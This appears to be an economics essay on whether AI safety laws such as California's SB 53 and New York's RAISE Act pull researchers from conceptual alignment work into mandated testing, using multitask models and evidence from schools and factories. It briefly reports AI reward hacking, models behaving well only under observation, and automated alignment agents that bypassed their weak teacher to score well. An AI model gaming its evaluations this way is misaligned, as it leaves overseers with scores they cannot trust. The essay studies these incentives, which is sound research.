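| Record of evaluations | Report to the AI Office | Public summary at each release | Public summary at each release |
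| Incident reports | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Outside assessment | Yes, under the code, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used any | Company discloses how far it used any |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Credit for research or new methods | Encouragement in the code's preamble | None for developers | None for developers |

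State lawmakers have argued most about outside audits. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The final law does not require them. New York passed an audit requirement and then dropped it. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, does require leading companies to submit their frameworks to annual audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

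Audits of this kind add documentation but don't examine the theorists' work. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May 2026, lists what an auditor would assess: whether the company followed its framework, where the framework is too unclear to check, whether its redactions were justified, and whether its statements about risk match the auditor's findings. An auditor could complete every item without assessing whether the company's reasoning about safety is sound.

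The states may soon go further. In September California enacted two laws on AI auditors, one of which creates a registry by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In November it published recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York legislators have proposed a second RAISE Act with state-licensed examiners, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

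Federal law could also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot itself repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and a House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, so a company that plans its staffing around the California rules cannot be sure how long they will last.

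### Little credit for research

SB 53 opens with findings, including that policymakers can "align incentives" to protect consumers and recognise leading safety practices. But the sections that bind companies contain only penalties. The closest thing to a reward is a clause under which developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice, and New York's law omits that clause.

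Both states make some provision for research outside the companies. California's SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research for the public benefit, but the plan takes effect only if the state budgets money for it. New York's law exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI. The exemption spares academic theorists some paperwork but doesn't give companies a reason to employ theorists.

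The European code comes closer to crediting new ideas. Its preamble encourages providers to advance the state of the art and states that those who can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means deserve recognition. A better way to test a model could qualify, but a theorist's argument that an existing test proves nothing would be hard to credit on these terms, because it leaves the company with less evidence of safety than it thought it had.

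Parts of these laws touch on the theorists' subject. A large developer in California must describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, and a good answer depends on whether a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. But to comply, the company only has to describe an approach and follow it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly relies on a mistaken theory therefore faces no fine unless a court finds its statement unreasonable. Without this exception, companies would have good reason to publish as little as possible. But the exception also means that better conceptual reasoning does very little to reduce a company's legal risk.

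SB 53 might help officials learn some of what insiders know. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety, or a violation of the law. These employees can often observe things that an official cannot verify. But a researcher who complains that nobody at the company is thinking about a problem any more would probably find it hard to show a specific danger.

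### What plays the part of α

Under a mandate, α is how much one more unit of measured work reduces the company's expected penalty. Suppose California's attorney general would sue in half of all cases where a company fails to file a required report, and would win the maximum fine of $1 million each time. The company would then save $500,000 on average by filing a required report, and nothing by filing a voluntary one.

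The cut-off is less sharp when nobody knows exactly how much work is enough. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and the company and the attorney general may disagree about what counts as one. Suppose the invented company, with 60 researchers on testing and 40 on theory, believes officials will require somewhere from 50 to 80 testers, with each number equally likely. Each tester it adds, up to a total of 80, then lowers the chance of a violation by about 3.3 percentage points.

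If a violation always led to California's maximum fine, an extra tester would save the company about $33,000. That would pay for less than six weeks of full-time work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human safety researchers. If the company had a turnover of €20 billion and faced the EU's maximum fine of €600 million, the same tester would save it €20 million. Both figures are too high, because real fines may be far smaller and a regulator will miss some violations. Even so, a credible threat of the EU fine could justify moving twenty theorists to testing, while California's fine alone would hardly justify moving one.

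Unfinished evaluations can also delay a release, because a California developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so delaying an important release by a week or two could easily cost it more than the largest California fine. For a company that intends to obey the law, the risk of delay is probably a stronger incentive than the fine, and it applies only to work that the report has to cover. A theorist's unfinished memo delays a launch only if the company has chosen to make the launch depend on it.

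### From the regulator to the researcher

Officials deal with the company and have little say over what individual researchers do. In California, the legislature sets the duties, the emergency services office receives the confidential summaries, and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Inside the company, the legal department lists the documents that are due, the head of safety finds people to produce them, and the researchers see that some projects now have a deadline and an official who will read the results.

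Managers can weaken the incentive the law creates or make it stronger. If the existing 60 testers can produce everything the law requires, the head of safety can tell the theorists to ignore the requirements. But a head of safety who needs some basis for promotions may start counting the reports each researcher finishes. The law would still require only a minimum, but the researchers would face something close to payment per report. An ambitious theorist might then move to testing even though the company had already complied.

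The company also faces pressure from investors and customers, who are principals too. They may push in the same direction as the mandate. SB 53 makes safety reports public, so a large business customer can compare them before signing a contract, and the company could then gain from testing beyond the legal minimum. But investors may also push against the mandate by demanding faster releases. If the regulator requires more documents and investors won't accept delay, the company can take people from the theorists without displeasing either, at least for some years, because neither can tell how much good theory the company has lost.

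### A floor is not a payment per unit

A mandate usually sets a minimum, with no reward for exceeding it, instead of paying for each extra unit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the European safety chapter "a minimum standard of practice". No law sets a minimum number of testers, but the documents these laws require take a certain amount of work, which we can express as a number of researchers. The table shows the effect on the invented company.

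| Researchers needed to comply | New hires | Testers | Theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

A required minimum of 50 testers has no effect because the company already employs 60. If the minimum is 80, the company can hire 20 more testers and keep all 40 of its theorists. If it cannot or will not hire, it has to move 20 theorists to testing, which halves their number. A minimum therefore displaces theorists only if it exceeds the number of testers the company would have employed anyway and something limits the company's total staff.

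The teacher's costs from the worked example show how a floor compares with a payment. Without any reward, she puts 0.67 units into basic skills, the measured task, and 0.67 into higher-order thinking. Suppose the school now keeps her on a fixed salary but requires at least m units of basic skills. If m is 0.5, she changes nothing. If m is above 0.67, she does exactly m and then does higher-order teaching until she stops enjoying it, as before:

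t2 = 1 − ½m

When m is 1.33, t2 is 0.33, the same division of effort she chose when the school paid her 0.5 per unit. A binding minimum therefore displaces as much unmeasured work as a payment that produces the same amount of measured work. A regulator cannot avoid the multitask problem by setting a minimum instead of offering a bonus.

Raising the penalty for missing a floor has a different effect from raising a payment. Meeting the floor of 1.33 raises the teacher's private cost from −0.67 to −0.50, so she complies if she expects to lose more than 0.17 by falling short. Doubling a penalty that is already above that level doesn't change how she divides her time, whereas doubling α from 0.5 to 1 eliminates her higher-order teaching. If companies know exactly what compliance requires, critics who fear for conceptual research should therefore worry less about the size of the fines than about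 the amount of work the documents take. Large fines threaten unmeasured work when the requirement is vague, because a cautious company will then do more than the minimum.

Under California's SB 53, a company plays a large part in setting its own minimum standard. It writes a safety framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it. A company with 60 testers can write a framework that describes the work they already do. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. For companies that were already doing this, SB 53 may have required little new testing, so it would be surprising if one of them lost fifteen or twenty theorists in response. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours this approach as a starting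 point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Letting companies write their own minimum standards also discourages ambitious promises, because the more a company promises in its framework, the greater its risk of being sued for falling short. This applies to promises about unmeasured work too. A company could promise, for instance, to have its theorists review every major safety argument before a release. The attorney general could check that the reviews took place, but not whether they were any good. The company would gain no legal credit for the promise and would lose some freedom to reassign its staff, so it has little reason to make it. A legislature could instead require companies to spend a set amount on research.

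The floor can also rise without any change in the law. Suppose the assessments and report for one release occupy eight researchers for a year. Six releases a year would then occupy 48 researchers, the number the company already has on testing, but ten would occupy 80. If competition for customers leads the company to release more often, a harmless requirement could begin to displace theoretical work. Both state laws also require frameworks to explain how the company incorporates the industry's best practices, and the European code expects a state-of-the-art framework. So when leading companies test more, they may raise the standard for all companies, including themselves.

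California's November recommendations would be a more abrupt change. If the state sets the baseline, a company can no longer choose one that it already meets. That may be a good reason to adopt the recommendations, since a baseline that never requires companies to do more doesn't make anyone safer. But it also makes displacement a more realistic worry than it is under SB 53.

### What compliance costs

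Determining whether compliance would take 50 researchers or 80 requires data on staff time, and the statutes do not help much. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law includes an estimate of that time or requires companies to report it.

The cost figures in the wider debate concern other rules, so applying them to a frontier company's safety team would be guesswork. Fortune (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems, and puts the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. Its examples include bias audits of hiring software. The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) draws on amendments to California's consumer privacy law and regulations under President Biden's AI order, and suggests that the total cost to the economy could run into billions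 of dollars.

New York's law requires large developers to jointly pay the operating costs of the new oversight office, but it does not set an amount. This charge takes money rather than researchers' time, so it would reduce theoretical work only if a company took it out of its safety budget. The law also fines a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its owners and contacts, but a lawyer or clerk can prepare that statement.

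The documents probably take the largest companies fairly little work to produce. California and New York both accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, such as the system card that a developer publishes to describe a new model. New York also copied so much of California's wording that one framework may meet most of the requirements in both states. Testing is likely to take far more time than writing up the results, but AI agents may be able to do a growing share of the testing. If they can, a minimum that takes 80 people to meet today might take far fewer in a few years, and the company could comply without moving anyone away from theory.

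Staffing records from before and after January 2026, broken down by type of work, would provide a much better answer. The companies have these records, but neither state law requires companies to publish them. New York's proposed second RAISE Act would require the biggest developers to report to officials every quarter how much of their AI research is automated. Those reports would not show how a company divides its safety researchers between testing and theory.

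## When a mandate displaces unmeasured work and when it adds to it

The teacher in the worked example gave up higher-order teaching because teaching basic skills made it more tiring. If basic-skills work had made higher-order teaching less tiring, paying her for test scores would have given the school more of both. An AI mandate could likewise displace unmeasured alignment work or add to it, depending on facts about AI companies that the basic model takes as given.

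### When testing makes theory easier

To see the reversal, we can keep the teacher's costs and change one sign:

C = ½(t1² + t2²) − ½t1t2 − t1 − t2

The tasks are now complements. Perhaps pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to argue. The teacher still works on each task until the next unit costs her what it earns, so C1 = t1 − ½t2 − 1 equals α, and C2 = t2 − ½t1 − 1 equals zero. The second equation gives t2 = 1 + ½t1, and therefore

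t1 = (6 + 4α)/3 and t2 = (6 + 2α)/3

In the table, each unit of either task is worth 1 to the school, and luck plays no part.

| Incentive strength α | t1 (measured) | t2 (unmeasured) | Joint surplus | t2 when the tasks were substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.83 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 0.00 |

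The teacher does more of both tasks here, even on a fixed salary, because each task makes the other easier, so only the direction of change down each column matters. The surplus peaks at α = 1.5, the value from the general formula, because higher-order teaching rises along with basic skills. A floor on basic skills has the same effect. If the school requires m units of basic skills, and m is above the 2 units she would do anyway, she chooses t2 = 1 + ½m units of higher-order teaching. A floor of 3 raises her higher-order teaching from 2 to 2.5.

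The main reason to treat testing and theory as substitutes in AI safety is that they need the same people. Designing a convincing test for deception takes much the same understanding of models as arguing about whether such a test could ever work, and few people have that understanding. Testing and theory are less likely to compete for computing power, because theorists need little of it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety research competes with capability research and customer services for the same chips. If mandated tests use up a safety team's computing power, its interpretability experiments will probably suffer before its conceptual research does.

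Anthropic has seen something like both effects under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards the company must have in place to what its models can do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal view by Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky, says the policy brought more people and attention to security but may also have drawn effort away from unglamorous basic security work. This is one insider's impression of a voluntary policy, and the work that may have been neglected was security, which is easier to check than theory. Still, it suggests that a rule can increase the total resources for safety while drawing effort away from some kinds of safety work.

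Experiments and theory may be complements, because theorists need facts to reason about. Theorists once had to rely on argument alone to judge whether a model might behave well only under observation. Experiments such as Lu Wang's, on models that think someone is watching, give them something to explain and can save them from spending months on a possibility that turns out not to arise. That saving lowers the cost of theory, and because the company responds to its own costs, it will then do more theory.

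When the invented company moves 15 of its 40 theorists to testing, the remaining 25 must each produce 60% more to keep its output of theory the same. One surprising test result could conceivably raise their output that much for a while. The eleventh run of a standard virus test almost certainly could not, although a long series of runs might show when some behaviour first appeared. Testing and theory are therefore likely to be complements when the tests are new and substitutes when they are routine. Laws tend to require routine tests, because officials can specify them in advance and ask for them again at each release.

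### A fixed number of researchers

The clearest treatment of a fixed budget has an AI system as the agent. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider a system that has limited computation to spread across many qualities of its work. Its designers care about all of these qualities but can evaluate only some of them. Wang and Huang use this to explain reward hacking, in which an AI earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted.

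Each quality has a true value to the designers, w. The evaluation gives each quality that it covers a reward weight, r. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation, and the rest of its behaviour follows the designers' real aims. The system then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

- measured: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

Every quality keeps the fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, but only the measured qualities gain extra weight. Since total effort is fixed and effort on each quality has diminishing returns, effort moves towards the measured qualities. Wang and Huang prove that the unmeasured qualities receive less effort than the designers would choose, and that the work as a whole is worth less to the designers. This holds whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation leaves out at least one quality.

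The same algebra can describe a company. Suppose it has 100 safety researchers and cannot hire, and testing and theory are equally valuable, so w is 1 for both. Each group's output is the square root of its size, so four people produce twice as much as one. The regulator rewards only testing. The company moves people between the groups until one more person would add the same weighted output in either, which makes each group's size proportional to the square of its weight. If half the company's behaviour follows the reward and r is 2, testing has a weight of 1.5 and theory 0.5. The squares are 2.25 and 0.25, a ratio of nine to one, so 90 researchers work on testing and 10 on theory.

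| Share of behaviour that follows the reward (λ) | Reward weight on testing (r) | Testers | Theorists | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 69 | 31 | 13.9 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 13.9 |

The 90-to-10 split removes four-fifths of the theorists but lowers the total value by only about 11%, because under the square root the first few people in any group add much more than the fortieth. The loss would be bigger if theory needed a large group of people arguing with one another. The curve also affects the split. If output levelled off faster, roughly as a logarithm does, the same weights would give about 75 testers and 25 theorists.

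The last two rows show that a reward can displace theory without being too generous. When r is 1, the reward matches testing's true value, and thirty theorists still move to testing. When the reward is half that value, nineteen move. With only two tasks and a fixed total, everyone who leaves theory must go to testing. Wang and Huang's claim that a measured task gets too little effort whenever the evaluation weights it below its true value therefore cannot be right in this case, though it can be true when there are several measured tasks. A regulator that gave heavy weight to tests for dangerous abilities and little to tests for deception could end up with too little deception testing, even though a company can document both.

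Nobody knows λ for any AI company. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it for an AI system by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. For a company, that would mean comparing its staffing with and without a mandate, which again requires records that companies do not publish. The model also makes the generous assumption that whatever companies do for reasons other than the reward serves the public. A company that privately valued theory half as much as testing would have 80 testers and 20 theorists before any law existed. A mandate could then displace fewer theorists, and repealing it would not raise their number to 50.

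Hiring eases the staffing constraint, but how much it helps depends on the kind of incentive. A company facing a floor on testing can meet it by hiring a fixed number of testers and keep its theorists on theory. If the company is instead rewarded for every unit of testing, it would assign most of its new staff to testing as well. At nine testers for each theorist, it would need 500 safety researchers to employ 50 theorists again. With λ at a fifth, it would need about 163.

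Wang and Huang also allow for work on a measured quality to improve an unmeasured one. This softens their result, but they argue that some neglect remains as long as the overlap is imperfect. For the company, the overlap has to be very large to make up for the staff that theory loses to testing. When headcount is fixed, moving one more person to testing increases the output of theory only if that person adds more to theory as a tester than as a theorist. That might be true of a company with many theorists and hardly any experiments, but it is harder to believe of one that already has 60 testers.

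The pressure on a fixed staff may grow as AI systems gain more tools, such as web browsers and payment systems. Each tool needs testing, and so does each pair of tools that a system might combine. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. According to Wang and Huang, evaluation budgets rarely keep up with this growth, so evaluations cover a shrinking share of an AI system's behaviour. A regulator could accept the shrinking coverage or require companies to test the new combinations. That requirement would raise the minimum amount of testing year after year.

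### Motivation and hiring

So far we have assumed that how much researchers like their work is fixed, but a reward may change it. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) describes a well-known experiment in which college students worked on an interesting puzzle, some for pay and some without. When all of them later had free time, the unpaid students spent more of it on the puzzle and reported more interest in it.

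Bénabou and Tirole explain such results by what people infer from a reward. Suppose a manager knows how tedious a series of tests will be and a new researcher does not. The researcher values finishing the tests at 5 and puts the boredom and effort at 4, so she would do them without a bonus. When the manager offers a bonus of 2, she infers that the work must be worse than she thought and raises her estimate of the boredom and effort to 6. She still does the tests, because 5 plus 2 is more than 6, but she stops when the bonus ends, because 5 is less than 6. In the full model, larger bonuses increase effort while they last but leave the agent with a lower opinion of the task.

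Unlike the mechanism in Holmström and Milgrom's model, this one reduces motivation for the task that earns the reward. By itself, it gives nobody a reason to abandon theory. It matters more if a mandate ends. If Congress overrode the state laws, a company whose staff had come to see testing as a chore for officials might test less than it did voluntarily before those laws existed.

However, Bénabou and Tirole find that a reward undermines motivation only if the party offering it knows something the agent does not, and is more inclined to offer a reward when the task is unattractive or the agent is less able. Otherwise, a reward can strengthen motivation. A state official seldom knows more than an AI company about how tedious a test is, so the effect is probably weak between a regulator and a company. It is more plausible between a head of safety and a new recruit.

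Regulators may eventually know more about the dangers of AI than any single company does, because they receive confidential incident reports from every company. If a regulator tightened its testing rules after reading several alarming reports, companies could reasonably infer that the risk was worse than they had thought. Their managers might then take all safety work more seriously, including theory. A mandate could add to unmeasured work in this way even if testing and theory were substitutes.

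Rewards also influence where people work. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) study employers who compete for talented staff but cannot tell in advance who is talented. Each worker has a measured task, such as sales, and an unmeasured one, such as cooperation or long-term investment. Workers do the unmeasured task only out of intrinsic motivation.

Competition between employers makes incentives stronger. For example, with the same effort, one researcher completes three evaluations a year and another completes one. A flat salary of 2 is equally attractive to both. A rival employer that pays 1 per evaluation offers the first researcher 3 and the second only 1, so it attracts the more productive researcher. Other employers have to respond, and the payment per evaluation can rise past the level that best balances measured and unmeasured work.

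In this model, the workforce creates the most value at an intermediate level of competition, because full competition makes incentives too strong and a dominant employer makes them too weak for less talented workers. For one simple cost function, Bénabou and Tirole work out when full competition is worse than a single employer. If half the workers are talented and the tasks compete for effort as strongly as the teacher's did, full competition is worse when a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than 2.25 times the difference in measured output between talented and ordinary workers.

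AI companies compete intensely for researchers. If a law requires companies to publish their test results, rivals can see which teams produce good tests and try to hire them. Rivals can learn much less about a theorist whose main achievement was an internal memo that stopped a bad project. The law could therefore raise the market rewards for testing well above what the regulator intended, even if no official pays or fines anyone per test.

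*Bonus Culture* assumes that people differ only in talent and care equally about the unmeasured task, so it does not show that mandates drive away the researchers who care most about theory. If a theorist finds a testing-focused company frustrating, they might leave for a university or a non-profit and continue the same work there. The company would then do less conceptual research, but the total amount done across all institutions might not fall.

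### What cheap automated testing would change

If AI agents can do most of the measured work, a company may be able to satisfy a regulator without reassigning any theorists. Chen and colleagues' agents, which devised ways to reduce known alignment failures, have shown promise. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment with promising results, in which Claude, the company's AI model, looked for ways to train a strong model using feedback from a weaker one. The setup is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

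The effect of such savings on theory depends on whether the company needs a set amount of testing or wants as much as it can get. Suppose agents allow one tester to do the work of four. A floor that used to take 80 testers would now take 20. The invented company, with 60 testers, would have 40 people to spare and could double its theory group.

In the version with square roots and a reward for every unit, the same technology has the opposite effect. The number of testers is now proportional to their productivity as well as to the square of testing's weight. Without any mandate, the even split of 50 and 50 becomes 80 testers and 20 theorists. With the mandate that produced a split of 90 to 10, only about three theorists remain. The first change is not a distortion, because testing has become a better use of people and a principal who could observe everything would make the same change. Theory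 could therefore shrink because testing is more productive, even if no law requires testing. If returns to testing diminished fast enough, as they would with a logarithmic curve, automation would leave the split unchanged.

The 40 spare people under the floor might not become theorists either. Some would lack the interest or training, and the company could move others to product work. The agents also create work for people who think well about evidence. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations, and deciding what an evaluation should count as success is partly conceptual. Automation could therefore make theorists more valuable to the company while leaving them less time for questions that have no evaluation.

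Such people have plenty to check. When Anthropic tried the agents' methods on new tasks, the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Some agents also looked for ways around the problem. In the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher.

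Anthropic also hopes that a general way to supervise strong models with weak ones could let AI systems help with research that has no objective score, including much of what Carlsmith calls conceptual. Measured research done now would then lead to more unmeasured research later. So far, researchers have got these results on problems they chose partly because a score existed, and the weaker results on code than on mathematics suggest that methods can fail to carry over even between tasks with clear answers. For the next few years, automation is more likely to reduce the work of required testing than to replace the theorists a company loses.

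### Rules that backfire without crowding anything out

A safety rule can fail, or even reduce safety, for reasons unrelated to how a company divides its researchers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* includes an example with one general developer and one specialist that adapts the developer's model. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the firms have agreed to split the revenue equally.

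Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm earns about 0.19. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49 but requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop spending on safety, and the specialist will still raise the product from 0 to 0.49, because a profit of about 0.005 is slightly better than abandoning the product. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

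The developer in this example cuts back because the law guarantees that somebody else will make up most of the difference. No theorist changes jobs, and the same thing would happen if both firms had unlimited staff. The remedy is also different. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Both firms would have liked to invest more from the start, but without the rule neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so.

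A version of that model with two attributes, safety and performance, supports the earlier point about complements. When investing in one attribute makes the other cheaper, and the floors apply to both firms, both exceed the required level of safety.

The backfiring may depend on details of the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms and finds no such effect. When the provider invests more in safety, the firms may invest less, but the combined level does not fall, and minimum standards on either the provider or the firms never reduce it. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the earlier model, the firms agree on how to share revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that cuts its spending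 keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so customers pay less for a less safe model.

Tsoy does find that the provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers, and that a very strict standard may lead firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but it excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. It therefore offers little reassurance about the laws in California and New York, which concern catastrophes and rely heavily on what companies report. It also treats safety investment as training data that a firm can buy by the unit, which excludes conceptual research. In either model, total safety investment could rise while companies closed their theory groups.

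A rule may also discourage a company from admitting what its tests show. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP, crossing a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic revised the policy partly because these consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. A law with the same structure could give officials a misleadingly low estimate of the risk, even if it didn't move any of a company's testers or theorists to other work.

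## Evidence from schools, medicine, factories and pollution control

To test whether rewards and rules displace unmeasured work, researchers have to observe work that the principal cannot, which is difficult. Economists have done this by setting a second exam, inspecting goods in secret and using satellites. Their studies cover teachers, doctors, factory workers and polluters, and most of the work they examine is far more routine than alignment research.

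### Teachers in Kenya and India

In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from a group of 100. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50. The charity ranked schools by their pupils' average scores on the district's exams and gave teachers at the winning schools goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. To discourage teachers from pushing out weak pupils, it assigned a very low score to anyone who missed an exam.

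By the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the charity's formula. (A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile.) About two-thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. The formula counted an absent pupil as scoring about 13 points, averaged over seven subjects, while those who took the exams scored 38 on average. Attendance at the exams rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 1.8 points to the average, and better answers added about 1.0.

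The charity also set its own exams, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, scores on the official exams rose by 0.14 standard deviations, while the estimated effect on the charity's exams was close to zero. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time, and pupils reported no more homework than before, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Pupils also gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned to guess when they did not know the answer. A year after the prizes ended, the gain on the prize formula had disappeared.

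In interviews, 75% of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports did not support this. A regulator that asks a company whether it has kept up its unmeasured work could get equally unreliable answers.

The Kenyan prizes did not clearly crowd out broader learning. Glewwe and colleagues did not find the decline one might expect if the two kinds of teaching were substitutes. But their estimate for the charity's exams has a margin of error of about 0.13 standard deviations in either direction, so they could have missed a modest loss or gain.

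A larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much better results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government schools. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In another 100, the teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's progress, and the rest offered no bonus. The rate was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average mathematics and language scores, above a 5% threshold in the first year. It was intended to make the average bonus about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

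After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in subjects that carried no bonus, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. These gains seem to have lasted. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school with teachers on individual bonuses scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.3 higher in social studies.

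Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for each pupil's progress in mathematics and language, the bonus schools had no remaining advantage in science or social studies. The teachers had apparently done nothing extra for these subjects. Their pupils could read better, and so they learned more from the same lessons. This mechanism differs from the complements in the model, although the result looks similar.

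If the rewarded and unrewarded work had been complements, the teachers would have done more of the unrewarded work. The Indian pupils benefited even though their teachers did not do more of it. Mandated testing could help alignment theory in the same way. If a company had to publish a surprising test result, theorists at universities could build on it even if the company did no more theory than before.

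The reason India did so much better than Kenya is unclear. Both countries had many absent teachers, and the rewards did not improve attendance in either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that low effort made bonuses safer in India, because when a quarter of teachers are absent and fewer than half are teaching at any given moment, the gain from more effort is likely to exceed the loss from misdirected effort. That argument seems to apply almost as well to Kenya. The exams may be a better explanation. A professional testing firm wrote India's exams, and about 30% of the questions tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools improved on these questions as well as on the routine ones, so drilling cannot explain the whole gain.

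The rewards also differed in form, as the Kenyan charity gave prizes to whole schools. In India, individual bonuses produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers may respond to a weak, shared reward with low-effort tactics, and need a stronger individual one before they change how they teach. If so, weakening a reward would not always protect the broader task.

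### Hidden quality in Chinese factories

The Indian teachers knew, at least in the second year, that outsiders would test their pupils in science and social studies. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, consider such awareness a common weakness of these studies. People may protect unrewarded work if they know that others can see it, particularly when they expect to keep working for the same employer. To test the theory properly, the researchers needed workers who believed that nobody could trace the quality of their work to them.

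The researchers studied 126 workers at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, who packed clocks, assembled alarm devices and did similar jobs. Managers recorded each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the goods, and did not record who had made the items they checked. For one period of six to eight hours, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. In one session, this added about 40% to the day's pay on average. For another period of similar length, the same worker received a letter of encouragement but no bonus. Meanwhile, inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked everything the workers made.

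The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the letter alone. For every 1,000 chances to make a mistake, workers made 9 before the experiment, 12 with the letter and 16 with the bonus. The factories still gained, because the extra output exceeded the extra defects. Whether such a trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does. A factory can replace a faulty clock, but one missed flaw in a safety argument could matter more than dozens of additional test reports.

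The averages combine two groups of workers who responded very differently. Those who normally earned an hourly wage produced 29% more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate rose by 97%. Those who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. In their 2018 article, Hong and colleagues also find a significant loss of quality only among hourly workers. The researchers tentatively suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could.

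An AI company that already tests its models heavily to reassure customers may resemble the piece-rate workers. A mandate would then change little, because testing has probably already displaced any work it was going to displace. A company that has so far let its researchers choose their own projects is closer to the workers on hourly wages, and a mandate could displace more of its unmeasured alignment work.

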